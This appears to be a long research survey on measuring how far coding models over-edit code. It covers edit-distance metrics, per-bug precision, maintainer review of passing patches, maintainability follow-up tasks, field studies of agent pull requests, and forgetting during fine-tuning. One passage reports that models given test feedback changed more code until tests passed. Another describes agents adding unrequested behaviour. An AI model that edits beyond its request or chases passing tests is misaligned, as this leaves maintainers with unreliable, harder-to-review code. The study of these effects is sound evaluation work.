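Over-editing and correctness seem closely related in Zhu and colleagues' data, at least when comparing models, although they conclude that the two are separate qualities. Across the 24 settings with reasoning turned on, the correlation between pass rate and excess edit distance works out at −0.91, so models that fixed more bugs also tended to make smaller repairs. One likely reason is that an extra change sometimes breaks something that the tests check.

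Models with similar pass rates can still differ widely in how much unnecessary code they change. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed 81.0% of the tasks, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but had an excess of 0.187. A reviewer also can't tell from a model's average pass rate whether a particular edit is needlessly large.

### What the needless changes are

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues collected the passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Five models had produced 530 such repairs on an enlarged set of 2,000 faulty functions. GPT-5.5 sorted them into types, and one repair could belong to several.

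| Type of change | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 added text parsing and checks for infinite numbers to a function with a faulty input check |
| Rewritten processing | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple fruit count with its own loops and dictionaries |
| Changed output or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved measurements as one list, where the original wrote one record per line |
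| New features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a legend, a grid and an average line to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in word list in case the usual one was missing |

Extra checks mostly take up the reviewer's time, but a changed output can break another program that reads the measurements one line at a time. The tests for that function still passed. The edit is an over-edit and, for anyone who relied on the old format, also a code regression.

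A model assigned the labels, but four other models and GPT-5.5 agreed well on most types when they labelled a sample of 500 repairs without knowing their source. They agreed least on whether an edit had changed the output or side effects, perhaps because that depends on what the original code was meant to do.

These extreme cases make up about 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs, and 32% of the passing repairs were no larger than the reference.

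### Asking the model to keep the code

The ordinary request in the study ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Researchers call this kind of instruction a preservation prompt. It changed the averages over the 50 settings as follows:

| | Ordinary request | Preservation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 0.195 | 0.131 |
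| Pass rate | 81.5% | 83.7% |

Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, and added complexity fell by 26.6% on average. The pass rate rose by about 2.3 points on average, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.1, and it rose in 40 of the 50 settings. DeepSeek R1's pass rate fell by almost four points.

The size of the drop suggests that some over-editing comes from how models interpret the request. The word "complete" in the ordinary prompt may have contributed, since it can suggest that the function is unfinished. A user who wants a minimal repair might not use that word, so the ordinary prompt could overstate how much models over-edit in everyday use.

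Stricter wording reduced the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the average excess fell from 0.123 with the ordinary request to 0.074 with the preservation prompt. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and limiting the edit to three lines reduced it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81% throughout.

The effect may be much weaker on larger tasks. Goel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, who found that asking for minimal changes barely reduced the size of edits to whole projects.

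### Scoring each bug separately

Excess edit distance counts a valid alternative fix as needless code if the fix is longer than the reference. It also gives no credit for fixing one of two bugs, because it excludes repairs that fail the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* describes two metrics that partly solve both problems.

Its builders had language models add bugs to working programs and recorded the lines that repair each one. For each bug in turn, the harness takes the reference fixes for all the other bugs and combines them with the model's own edit for this bug. It then runs the tests. Let sᵢ be 1 if they pass for bug i and 0 if they don't. For a program with k bugs,

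recall = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

precision = (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₖmₖ) / L

L is the number of lines the model changed, and mᵢ is the number of those lines needed to fix bug i. To find mᵢ, the harness searches for the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the bug, then caps mᵢ at the length of the reference fix plus a two-line tolerance.

A model might fix a program with two one-line bugs by changing 12 lines. Of those lines, one is needed to repair the first bug and three to repair the second, which is within the tolerance. Recall is 100% and precision is (1 + 3)/12, or 33%. Another model fixes only one of the bugs and changes only that line. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, but its edit fails the tests, so it counts as a failure in the pass rate.

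The main version of the benchmark has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. These are some of its results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

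DeepSeek has the highest pass rate in the table, but more than half of the lines it changed did not need changing. All the models were told to make minimal edits. Without that instruction, on a sample of programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%.

DeepSeek's recall is lower than its pass rate, even though a program that passes all its tests should have no bugs left. This can happen because a complete rewrite may not fit into the reference program one bug at a time, so the harness can count a bug as unfixed even when the model's full answer works. Recall therefore also falls when a model rewrites too much.

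The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be on a typical set of bugs. The builders started with 7,589 programs and removed the 1,838 that at least seven of their nine models had repaired with perfect scores, including for precision. Removing them makes the differences between models easier to see, as Aider's filter did for Polyglot, but it also makes over-editing look more common.

A smaller set of 484 programs, nearly half of them from real software projects, has bugs that span several lines. Among the newer models tested on this set, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 75.8% and a precision of 77.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and a precision of 77.8%, so a model doesn't have to rewrite a lot of code to pass.

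Giving models up to three attempts raised their pass rates, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, even when the models could see the tests and error messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached a precision of only about 50%. The models seem to have used the feedback to change more code until the tests passed, which would raise a score based only on the final tests.

The builders also asked experienced Python programmers to rate patches from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were. These ratings agreed well with precision (rank correlation 0.72), though the two can still differ on individual patches.

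### When a larger edit is an improvement

Some extra changes make code better. In the benchmark paper's inspection of passing repairs that had lost precision, 1.9% had lost it because they fixed a bug that was also in the reference solution. Another 13.7% were correct fixes that were longer than necessary. The largest group, 66.8%, had changed code that was already correct.

Another argument is that programmers should improve code whenever they work on it. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, one commenter recalls the advice to "refactor as you go", which means tidying the surrounding code while making a change. The commenter says people seldom did this, and its drawbacks are becoming clear now that models do.

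In *Free Idea*, the programmer Beck wants coding agents to tidy code, but in small, safe steps that keep changes to its structure apart from changes to its behaviour. A reviewer could then check that the tidying leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and check the bug fix separately. By that standard, GPT-5.4's 60-line repair is flawed because it mixes the one necessary correction with new behaviour. Excess edit distance counts only tokens, so it would penalise a careful tidy-up just as much.

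Whether an extra change is welcome also depends on the request. Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local bug fixes and exclude new features and planned restructuring, where the user may want a broad rewrite. Their functions average ten lines of Python and never exceed 34. In code that short, a few defensive checks make up a large share of the function, and the model can't see whether other code depends on the function. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models edit a large project.

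### Newer models in whole projects

Goel and colleagues studied over-editing in whole projects, with newer models. They collected 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI coding agent with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the projects' developers. Of the extra edits, 61% were in test files and 13% in documentation. Outside the test files, the median model changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. The added tests caught 68% of the small bugs that researchers planted in the patched code, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A measure based on total size would count these added tests against the model.

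The researchers divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. On average, 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% in the developers' patches.

That comparison depends heavily on the rule for "needed". Tests miss some behaviour that developers meant to add, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write small programs to check whether undoing a block changed what the code did. They then compared three rules:

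| A code block is needed if undoing it … | Unneeded in agents' patches | Unneeded in developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes the tests fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' version also has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour at all | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Agents look better than developers under two of the three rules and worse under the other. The middle rule favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. The last rule is too lenient on both because it treats any change in behaviour as needed, even one nobody requested. The data therefore don't show whether agents over-edit more than developers.

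There is clearer evidence that some of the extra code matters. The researchers checked 3,559 of the agents' code blocks that the tests didn't need. Of these, 45% changed what the program did, and the developers' version behaved like the program without the block. For instance, some raised an error on an input that used to work.

The method can also miss the kind of rewrite that Zhu and colleagues measured. The ten new lines of `moving_average` form a single block, and undoing that block brings the bug back, so the method would count the whole rewrite as needed. Excess edit distance detects the rewrite but can't show whether an extra test or feature is useful, so each method covers some of what the other misses.

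Models with similar pass rates left very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across the 18 models, the pass rate had almost no relation to the share of needed code. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code, the opposite of the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' short functions. This may be because DeepSWE's tasks require whole features, which leave more room to add things that the tests don't check.

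In the Hacker News discussion, Willison said he hadn't seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. Goel and colleagues' results partly support this, because most of the code in the newer models' patches was needed. But their study covers only successful runs, mainly in one coding agent, and no person has checked which blocks a reviewer would remove.

The researchers also tried to remove the unneeded code automatically. They first asked each model to justify every part of its own patch and drop any part it couldn't justify. This removed 36% of the unneeded blocks, but about a third of the blocks dropped were needed. A second method undid a block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. After the second method, 11% of the patches no longer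 solved their task, mostly because the removed code handled behaviour that none of those tests covered.

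## Asking whether passing edits are fit to keep

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, usually want an edit to pass the tests before they read it. They then check what the tests can't measure, including whether the edit follows the project's conventions, reuses existing functions, is easy to read, and comes with its own tests and documentation. They also consider whether it will make later changes harder.

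An edit can fail on the last point alone. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. The request is to add a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the program. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper:

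```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text and a test of the output gives the same result for both. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the second version will put half of each warning in the file and half on the screen.

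Missing tests are another common fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that only one fix in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they wouldn't reveal the problem if it came back.

### Maintainers review edits that passed

To find out how often such faults matter, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 edits by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published counts by model add up to 265 edits that passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 failed.

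METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged into their main code. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written which edit. The maintainers either accepted each edit or requested changes and gave a reason.

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human fixes, or 68%. METR treats this as the noise in human review and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After that adjustment, about half of the edits that had passed the tests were still not good enough to merge, and the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than under the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

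The 68% baseline comes from so few fixes that the true figure could easily be 13 points higher or lower, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's edits, the adjusted rate is 50% with a baseline of 68%, but it would be 62% with a baseline of 55% and 42% with a baseline of 81%.

Many of the rejected human fixes needed only a little more work, since the maintainers rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore also tried a more lenient rule that accepted any edit rated above 80%. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but applying it still cut the models' scores roughly in half.

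The reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality.** The edit was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Breaking other code.** The edit solved the problem but damaged something else.
- **Core functionality.** The edit didn't properly solve the problem.

The last two groups are false passes, so better tests could close part of the gap. The mix of reasons also differed between models, with GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its edits, because much of the gain came from edits with poor code quality.

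METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their edits after review. Better prompts could probably fix many of the quality problems. Other features of the study favoured the models. For instance, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the merged fixes.

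The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from the project rather than the reviewer.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any edit that failed the tests. In a check of 31 such edits, covering 27 tasks, the tests had rejected a valid edit in only one task. Aggarwal and Hu's much larger study suggests that tests reject valid edits more often than that. If so, the gap is somewhat narrower than METR reports.

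### A second change on top of the first

Reviewers can only predict whether an edit will make later work harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measure it directly with a method called CodeThread, which turns an ordinary benchmark task into two edits:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns and keep their names and parameters.
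2. A model reads a description of the missing behaviour and writes the bodies again.
3. The researchers keep this new code only if it passes every pass-to-pass test and still fails every fail-to-pass test. As far as the tests can show, it now behaves like the project's original code, including the bug or missing feature.
4. The same model attempts the benchmark's original task twice, starting once from the human-written code and once from its own.
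5. The benchmark's tests score both attempts.

The model, the request and the tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in pass rate must come from the starting code. Patel and colleagues used four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The table adds up their published results for the 406 tasks on which all four models produced usable code in the first step.

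| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |

The average drop is 5.5 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 13.1 points is the largest drop among 16 comparisons (GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro). The drop averaged 8.2 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganise code, and 4.1 for bug fixes.

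Each model made only one attempt from each starting point, so some differences are luck. In 454 cases, a model solved a task from one starting point and failed from the other. About 292 of these successes started from the human code and about 162 from the model's own code, a gap of 6.1 standard errors by McNemar's test. The same task can appear up to four times, once per model, but even if those four results were always identical, the gap would still be about three standard errors.

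### Why complexity scores missed the difference

Patel and colleagues compared the two versions of the code on four common measures of maintainability: cognitive complexity, which Zhu and colleagues also used; cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function; Halstead volume, which measures size from the operators and the values they act on; and the number of statements. None of these measures, applied to the starting code, helped predict which version the model would fail on.

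What did help was whether the model had changed how the code treats bad input or errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version led to a solution were 1.83 times as high. Such a change can leave the complexity scores almost untouched, as in these two functions:

```python
def port(settings):
    return settings["port"]
```

```python
def port(settings):
    return settings.get("port")
```

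Two functions that read a setting each have one path and one statement. If the setting is missing, the first raises an error and the second returns `None`, Python's empty value. Both pass tests that always supply the setting. If the next edit adds a start-up check that relies on the error to detect an incomplete configuration, the check works with the first function but never triggers with the second.

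This explains only a small part of the gap. A model used as a judge traced about a fifth of the failures on agent code to changed input or error handling, and about three quarters remain unexplained.

Familiarity is another possible cause. The human code is public, so the models may have seen it in training along with the fix that followed, and a remembered fix fits the original code better than a rewrite. The tests for the second edit also come from the project, so they may require the original code's way of handling errors. Part of the drop may therefore reflect how far the code has moved from the original rather than how hard it is to maintain. Repeating the experiment on projects too recent for the models' training data would test whether familiarity contributes.

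CodeThread also covers only one later edit, and always by a model. People might find the same code easier or harder to build on.

### What happens to agents' code in real projects

Field studies follow agents' code after maintainers have accepted it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests that five agents and human developers opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The code Claude Code added was typically nested four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people. But its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people.

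The agents differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from people. Codex had a revert (a commit that undoes earlier work) within 90 days on 6.1% of its merged pull requests, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts may have undone somebody else's work.

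Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to that file per 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of this tenfold advantage comes from dividing by the size of the change. A rate of 0.5 on a 495-line change is about 2.5 commits, and 5.3 on a 52-line change is about 2.8. Multiplying medians gives only an estimate, but Kraishan's comparison of raw commit counts also found a negligible difference.

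Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects over about a year until another commit changed or removed it, and looked at why. Later commits replaced agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' lines.

Review before merging seems to help. In Xia and Miller's data, maintenance of agents' code was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review. A large number of commits before merging can also be a warning sign. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that, within the same project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits before merging had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix afterwards.

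### How the measure can reverse the verdict

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much such findings depend on the method. They ran 88 analyses, each with a defensible combination of choices, of how soon later commits changed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests. Each result is a hazard ratio, the rate at which later commits change agents' lines divided by the rate for people's lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

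For Devin's code, the ratio falls on either side of 1:

| How the analysis counts | Hazard ratio for Devin |
|---|---|
| Each line once, only in projects with both Devin's and people's code | 0.62 |
| Each line once, in all projects | 0.90 |
| Each pull request once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines once | 1.56 |
| Each line once, only code followed for at least eight months | 1.70 |

One enormous pull request explains much of this. It contains 41.7% of Devin's lines, and later commits changed only 4.8% of those lines. It dominates the results when counting by line, but is only one of 412 when counting by pull request. The eight-month rule excludes it.

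How researchers calculate uncertainty matters just as much. One commit often changes many lines in a project, so those lines aren't independent evidence. When the researchers ignored this, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code was changed significantly sooner than people's. When they allowed for it, only three did, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within the same projects showed no significant difference, but only 31 projects had both kinds of code, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

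Results were more consistent for agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. In 42 of 44 analyses, their code lasted longer than code written by people, though in many of those the difference wasn't significant.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data. Agents' code needed 32% less fixing than people's when they used keyword rules to identify fixes, and 37% more when they used language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results make Xia and Miller's 46% look less certain, but they don't overturn the finding, because Xia and Miller's labels agreed with a person's far better than these keyword rules did.

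Code that nobody has changed isn't necessarily better than code that has been changed, because people change good code to add features and leave bad code alone when nobody uses it. Field studies are also a poor substitute for a controlled benchmark because they include only code that maintainers accepted, and developers choose which tasks to give to which agent. The most useful result from these studies may be that people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code, which makes CodeThread's lack of human follow-up edits a serious gap.

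### Three ways to add this judgement to a benchmark

Human review is the most direct way to judge whether an edit is fit to keep, but every new model requires another round of paid review. Its verdicts are also hard to reproduce, since reviewers rejected 15 human-written fixes that had already been merged. METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code, so the same reviewers might judge differently a year later.

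With a written scoring guide, most of the work comes before grading. For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. Each guide lists blockers, which an edit must meet to be merged, and lesser criteria such as style. An edit that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other edit gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

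Ordinary tests check whether the edit works. The harness also runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, and checks that the edit stays within limits on its size and which files it changes. A language model judges qualities such as readability against written criteria. To check a grading guide, its author writes a bad solution designed to pass and a valid but unusual one that should pass.

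Lu, Pan and colleagues say this produces 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but they apply that figure to false passes in one place and to all errors in another. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because the tasks are private to keep them out of training data.

The scores also depend heavily on how strict the guides are. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third to sixth among eight models. Epoch AI lists the two versions separately, and its *FrontierCode 1.1* page covers only the older one.

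Model judges are cheap and can score partial success, but they also make mistakes. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, had a model rate each of 353 edits twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by more than 20 points for 41 edits, and experts found 29 of those 41 incomplete. Eight of the incomplete edits were among the 100 that had passed the tests. The experts reviewed only those 41 edits, so these figures leave out faults that the model missed both times.

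The wording of the judge's instructions can also favour one solution. A prompt in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) asks a model to compare an edit with the reference solution and rate it from 1 to 5. An edit that solves the core problem but may differ slightly in approach or style gets a 4, so a correct edit can lose a point just for differing from the reference.

Follow-up tasks in the style of CodeThread need no judge, because tests decide the result. They require extra model runs but no reviewers' time. In CodeThread, each model built on its own code. For a fair ranking, one fixed model should instead make the second edit on every competitor's code. The ranking would then depend on that model and would need redoing once it was no longer available. The effect is also small, so 100 tasks would probably be too few to distinguish two models by it.

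### Why tests should stay the main score

Tests take little effort to run, give repeatable results, and check something that nearly every maintainer requires. An edit that fails fair tests is rarely worth merging, so the other measures are mostly useful for sorting the edits that pass.

The newer measures also rely on tests. FrontierCode gives no credit for good style to an edit that doesn't work, and *SecProbe* keeps test results as its reported score. *SWE Atlas* has models write tests and bases the score only on whether those tests work and cover what was missing. It reports their style and placement separately. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes scoring guides meant for projects without tests, but the researchers used pass-or-fail labels from a benchmark to choose the prompt that writes the guides.

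The strongest objection is that the gap between passing and mergeable edits differs from model to model. If GPT-5 and a Claude model pass equally often but maintainers reject more of GPT-5's edits, the pass rate alone won't show a difference that matters to whoever maintains the code. Replacing the pass rate with reviewers' opinions would make scores hard to compare, but benchmarks could report reviewers' acceptance rate in a second column. Reviewers could judge a random sample of each model's passing edits, with merged human fixes hidden among them as in METR's study. With 100 edits per model, the acceptance rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to reveal a gap as large as the ones METR found.

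## Checking what a model loses when trained to edit

Fine-tuning a model on edits adjusts its weights to make the edited code in each training example a more likely reply. The model's other skills, such as writing new programs or solving algebra problems, depend on the same weights, and nothing in the examples penalises a change that damages those skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses the established term for this damage, catastrophic forgetting, which means that a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new tasks.

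An editing benchmark contains only edit tasks, so its score can rise while the model gets worse at everything else.

### Testing before and after

Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting by testing each trained model on the new task and on a group of unrelated benchmarks, where any drop counts as forgetting. For a model trained to edit code, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the test sets before training. They should cover editing, writing new code and tasks outside programming.
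2. Run the original model on all of them and save the result for every task.
3. Train the model.
4. Run the trained model with the same prompts, harness and settings.
5. Compare the two runs task by task, and check whether each change is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat with other training settings.

Stronger training can increase both what a model gains on the new task and what it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models and compared training methods by how much each forgot for the same gain.

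### What NextCoder learned from

The NextCoder models are a good example because Aggarwal and colleagues tested them for lost abilities as well as for editing. They trained on about 254,000 examples. Half were GitHub commits, which are saved changes to a project with a short message describing each one. The other half were synthetic, and GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B produced them in four steps:

1. Starting from a piece of real code, the model wrote a new problem and a program with deliberate flaws, such as slow or insecure code.
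2. It wrote an improved version.
3. It wrote the request in four styles, from detailed instructions to a casual sentence or a conversation.
4. It scored the example out of 10 on five criteria. The example stayed only if the average was at least 7 and every score was above 5.

The filter relied on a model's judgement, not tests. Three programmers rated the edits in a sample of 100 Python examples at 4.83 out of 5 for correctness, although one of the weaker examples would have crashed.

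Another small model, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, scored lower on Aider's first benchmark after training on either half of the data alone. Its score fell from 43.6% to 21.1% with only the commits and to 33.8% with only the synthetic examples.

### Keeping the largest 5% of the changes

To limit the damage, Aggarwal and colleagues devised a training method called SeleKT, short for selective knowledge transfer. It works as follows:

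1. Train all the weights in the ordinary way for one epoch, which is one pass through the examples.
2. For each weight, calculate how far it has moved from its original value.
3. In each layer of the model, keep the 5% of changes that are largest and reset the other weights to their original values.
4. Train all the weights again from there, and repeat the selection after every epoch. NextCoder trained for three.

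If θ is the current list of weights and θ₀ the original list, the selection step is

θ ← θ₀ + γ × (θ − θ₀)

where γ is 1 for the weights that keep their change and 0 for the rest. In a layer of 20 weights, an epoch might move one weight by 0.03 and the others by 0.01 or less. SeleKT keeps the change of 0.03 and undoes the other 19. The next epoch again trains all 20, so a different weight may come out ahead.

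Other methods choose in advance which weights training can change. The widely used LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand which weights matter for editing, so the choice should depend on how the weights change during training.

The timing of the selection matters too. With a single selection at the end of training, the 7-billion-weight model scored 53.2% on Aider's first benchmark, compared with 65.7% with selection after every epoch. But on HumanEvalFix, the set of small functions with planted bugs, the single selection did better, scoring 84.2% against 81.1%.

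SeleKT limits how many weights change, but not how much each one changes, so it can't guarantee that the model keeps its other skills. For the versions that changed 20% and 50% of the weights, Aggarwal and colleagues published only editing scores, so their results don't show how the share of changed weights affects other skills.

### NextCoder's other abilities

They tested code generation on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra test cases. The table compares SeleKT with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and TIES, a method that merges a fine-tuned model back into the original.

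| Training | Qwen 7B, HumanEval+ | Qwen 7B, MBPP+ | DeepSeekCoder, HumanEval+ | DeepSeekCoder, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 72.5% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 59.5% |
| LoRA | 81.7% | 70.9% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| TIES | 82.3% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 64.0% |
| SeleKT | 84.8% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen model solved ten fewer of the 164 HumanEval+ problems and 20 fewer of the 378 MBPP+ problems. If the runs were independent, the loss would be about 1.5 standard errors on each benchmark and 2.1 on the two combined. After training with SeleKT, the model solved one fewer problem on HumanEval+ and two fewer on MBPP+ than before training.

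They also tested SeleKT on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on the science and engineering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last column below gives the margin within which chance alone would move the difference between two independent runs 95% of the time.

| NextCoder-7B | Questions | Before | After | Change in points | Range of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
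| HumanEval+ | 164 | 85.4% | 84.8% | −0.6 | ±7.7 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 72.5% | 72.0% | −0.5 | ±6.4 |
| GSM8K | about 1,320 | 83.40% | 81.65% | −1.75 | ±2.9 |
| MMLU | about 3,150 | 53.0% | 54.5% | +1.5 | ±2.5 |

All four changes are within noise, as are those of NextCoder-32B, which lost 1.06 points on GSM8K and gained 0.8 on MMLU. But this doesn't prove that nothing was lost. HumanEval+ is so small that the model could have lost several points of real ability without the score clearly showing it. Comparing the two runs question by question might also show that the GSM8K losses are real, since both models' scores fell.

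SeleKT seems to have done little harm to mathematical ability and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have done little harm, but Aggarwal and colleagues didn't publish GSM8K or MMLU scores for it.

### A training method that made editing worse

Ordinary fine-tuning on edits also lowered most of the editing scores. Each cell below gives the score before and after training for one size of Qwen2.5-Coder.

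| Model | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit | Aider's first benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 73.2 → 76.2 | 37.1 → 32.4 | 36.8 → 30.1 |
| 7B | 73.8 → 70.1 | 48.1 → 36.7 | 59.4 → 48.9 |
| 7B, better settings | 73.8 → 78.6 | 48.1 → 46.2 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
| 14B | 87.8 → 79.9 | 58.1 → 42.4 | 66.9 → 36.8 |

A developer who tested the 3B model, or the 7B model with better settings, only on HumanEvalFix would conclude that the training had worked, although both models got worse on the other two benchmarks. HumanEvalFix tests repairs to small functions, while Aider's exercises start from nearly empty stubs, so part of the drop on Aider may be a loss of skill at writing new code.

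Aggarwal and colleagues searched for the better settings in the third row to make the comparison with SeleKT fairer, but they published no HumanEval+ or MBPP+ scores for that version. The drop from 85.4% to 79.3% on HumanEval+ appears to belong to the weaker version, so it may overstate how much a model would lose with well-tuned ordinary training. SeleKT still scored higher than the better version on all three editing benchmarks, by 13 points on Aider's.

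### Training a model to make small edits

Developers can also train a model to stop over-editing, and that training carries the same risk. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programs with one to ten planted faults. They tested it on the fault types from training and on 20 new types, such as a swap of `min` and `max` or of `break` and `continue`. They compared four kinds of training:

- **Supervised training** on the reference repairs, which just undo the faults.
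- **Supervised training on the model's own repairs.** The model wrote eight repairs per program, and the researchers kept the three smallest that passed the tests.
- **Preference training**, which teaches the model to favour its smallest passing repair over its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which the model writes repairs during training, a program scores each one, and the weights shift towards the repairs with higher scores.

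| Training | Familiar faults fixed | New faults fixed | Excess edit distance on new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% (−14.9) |
| Supervised, own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% (−6.9) |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% (−4.6) |
| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% (+0.6) |

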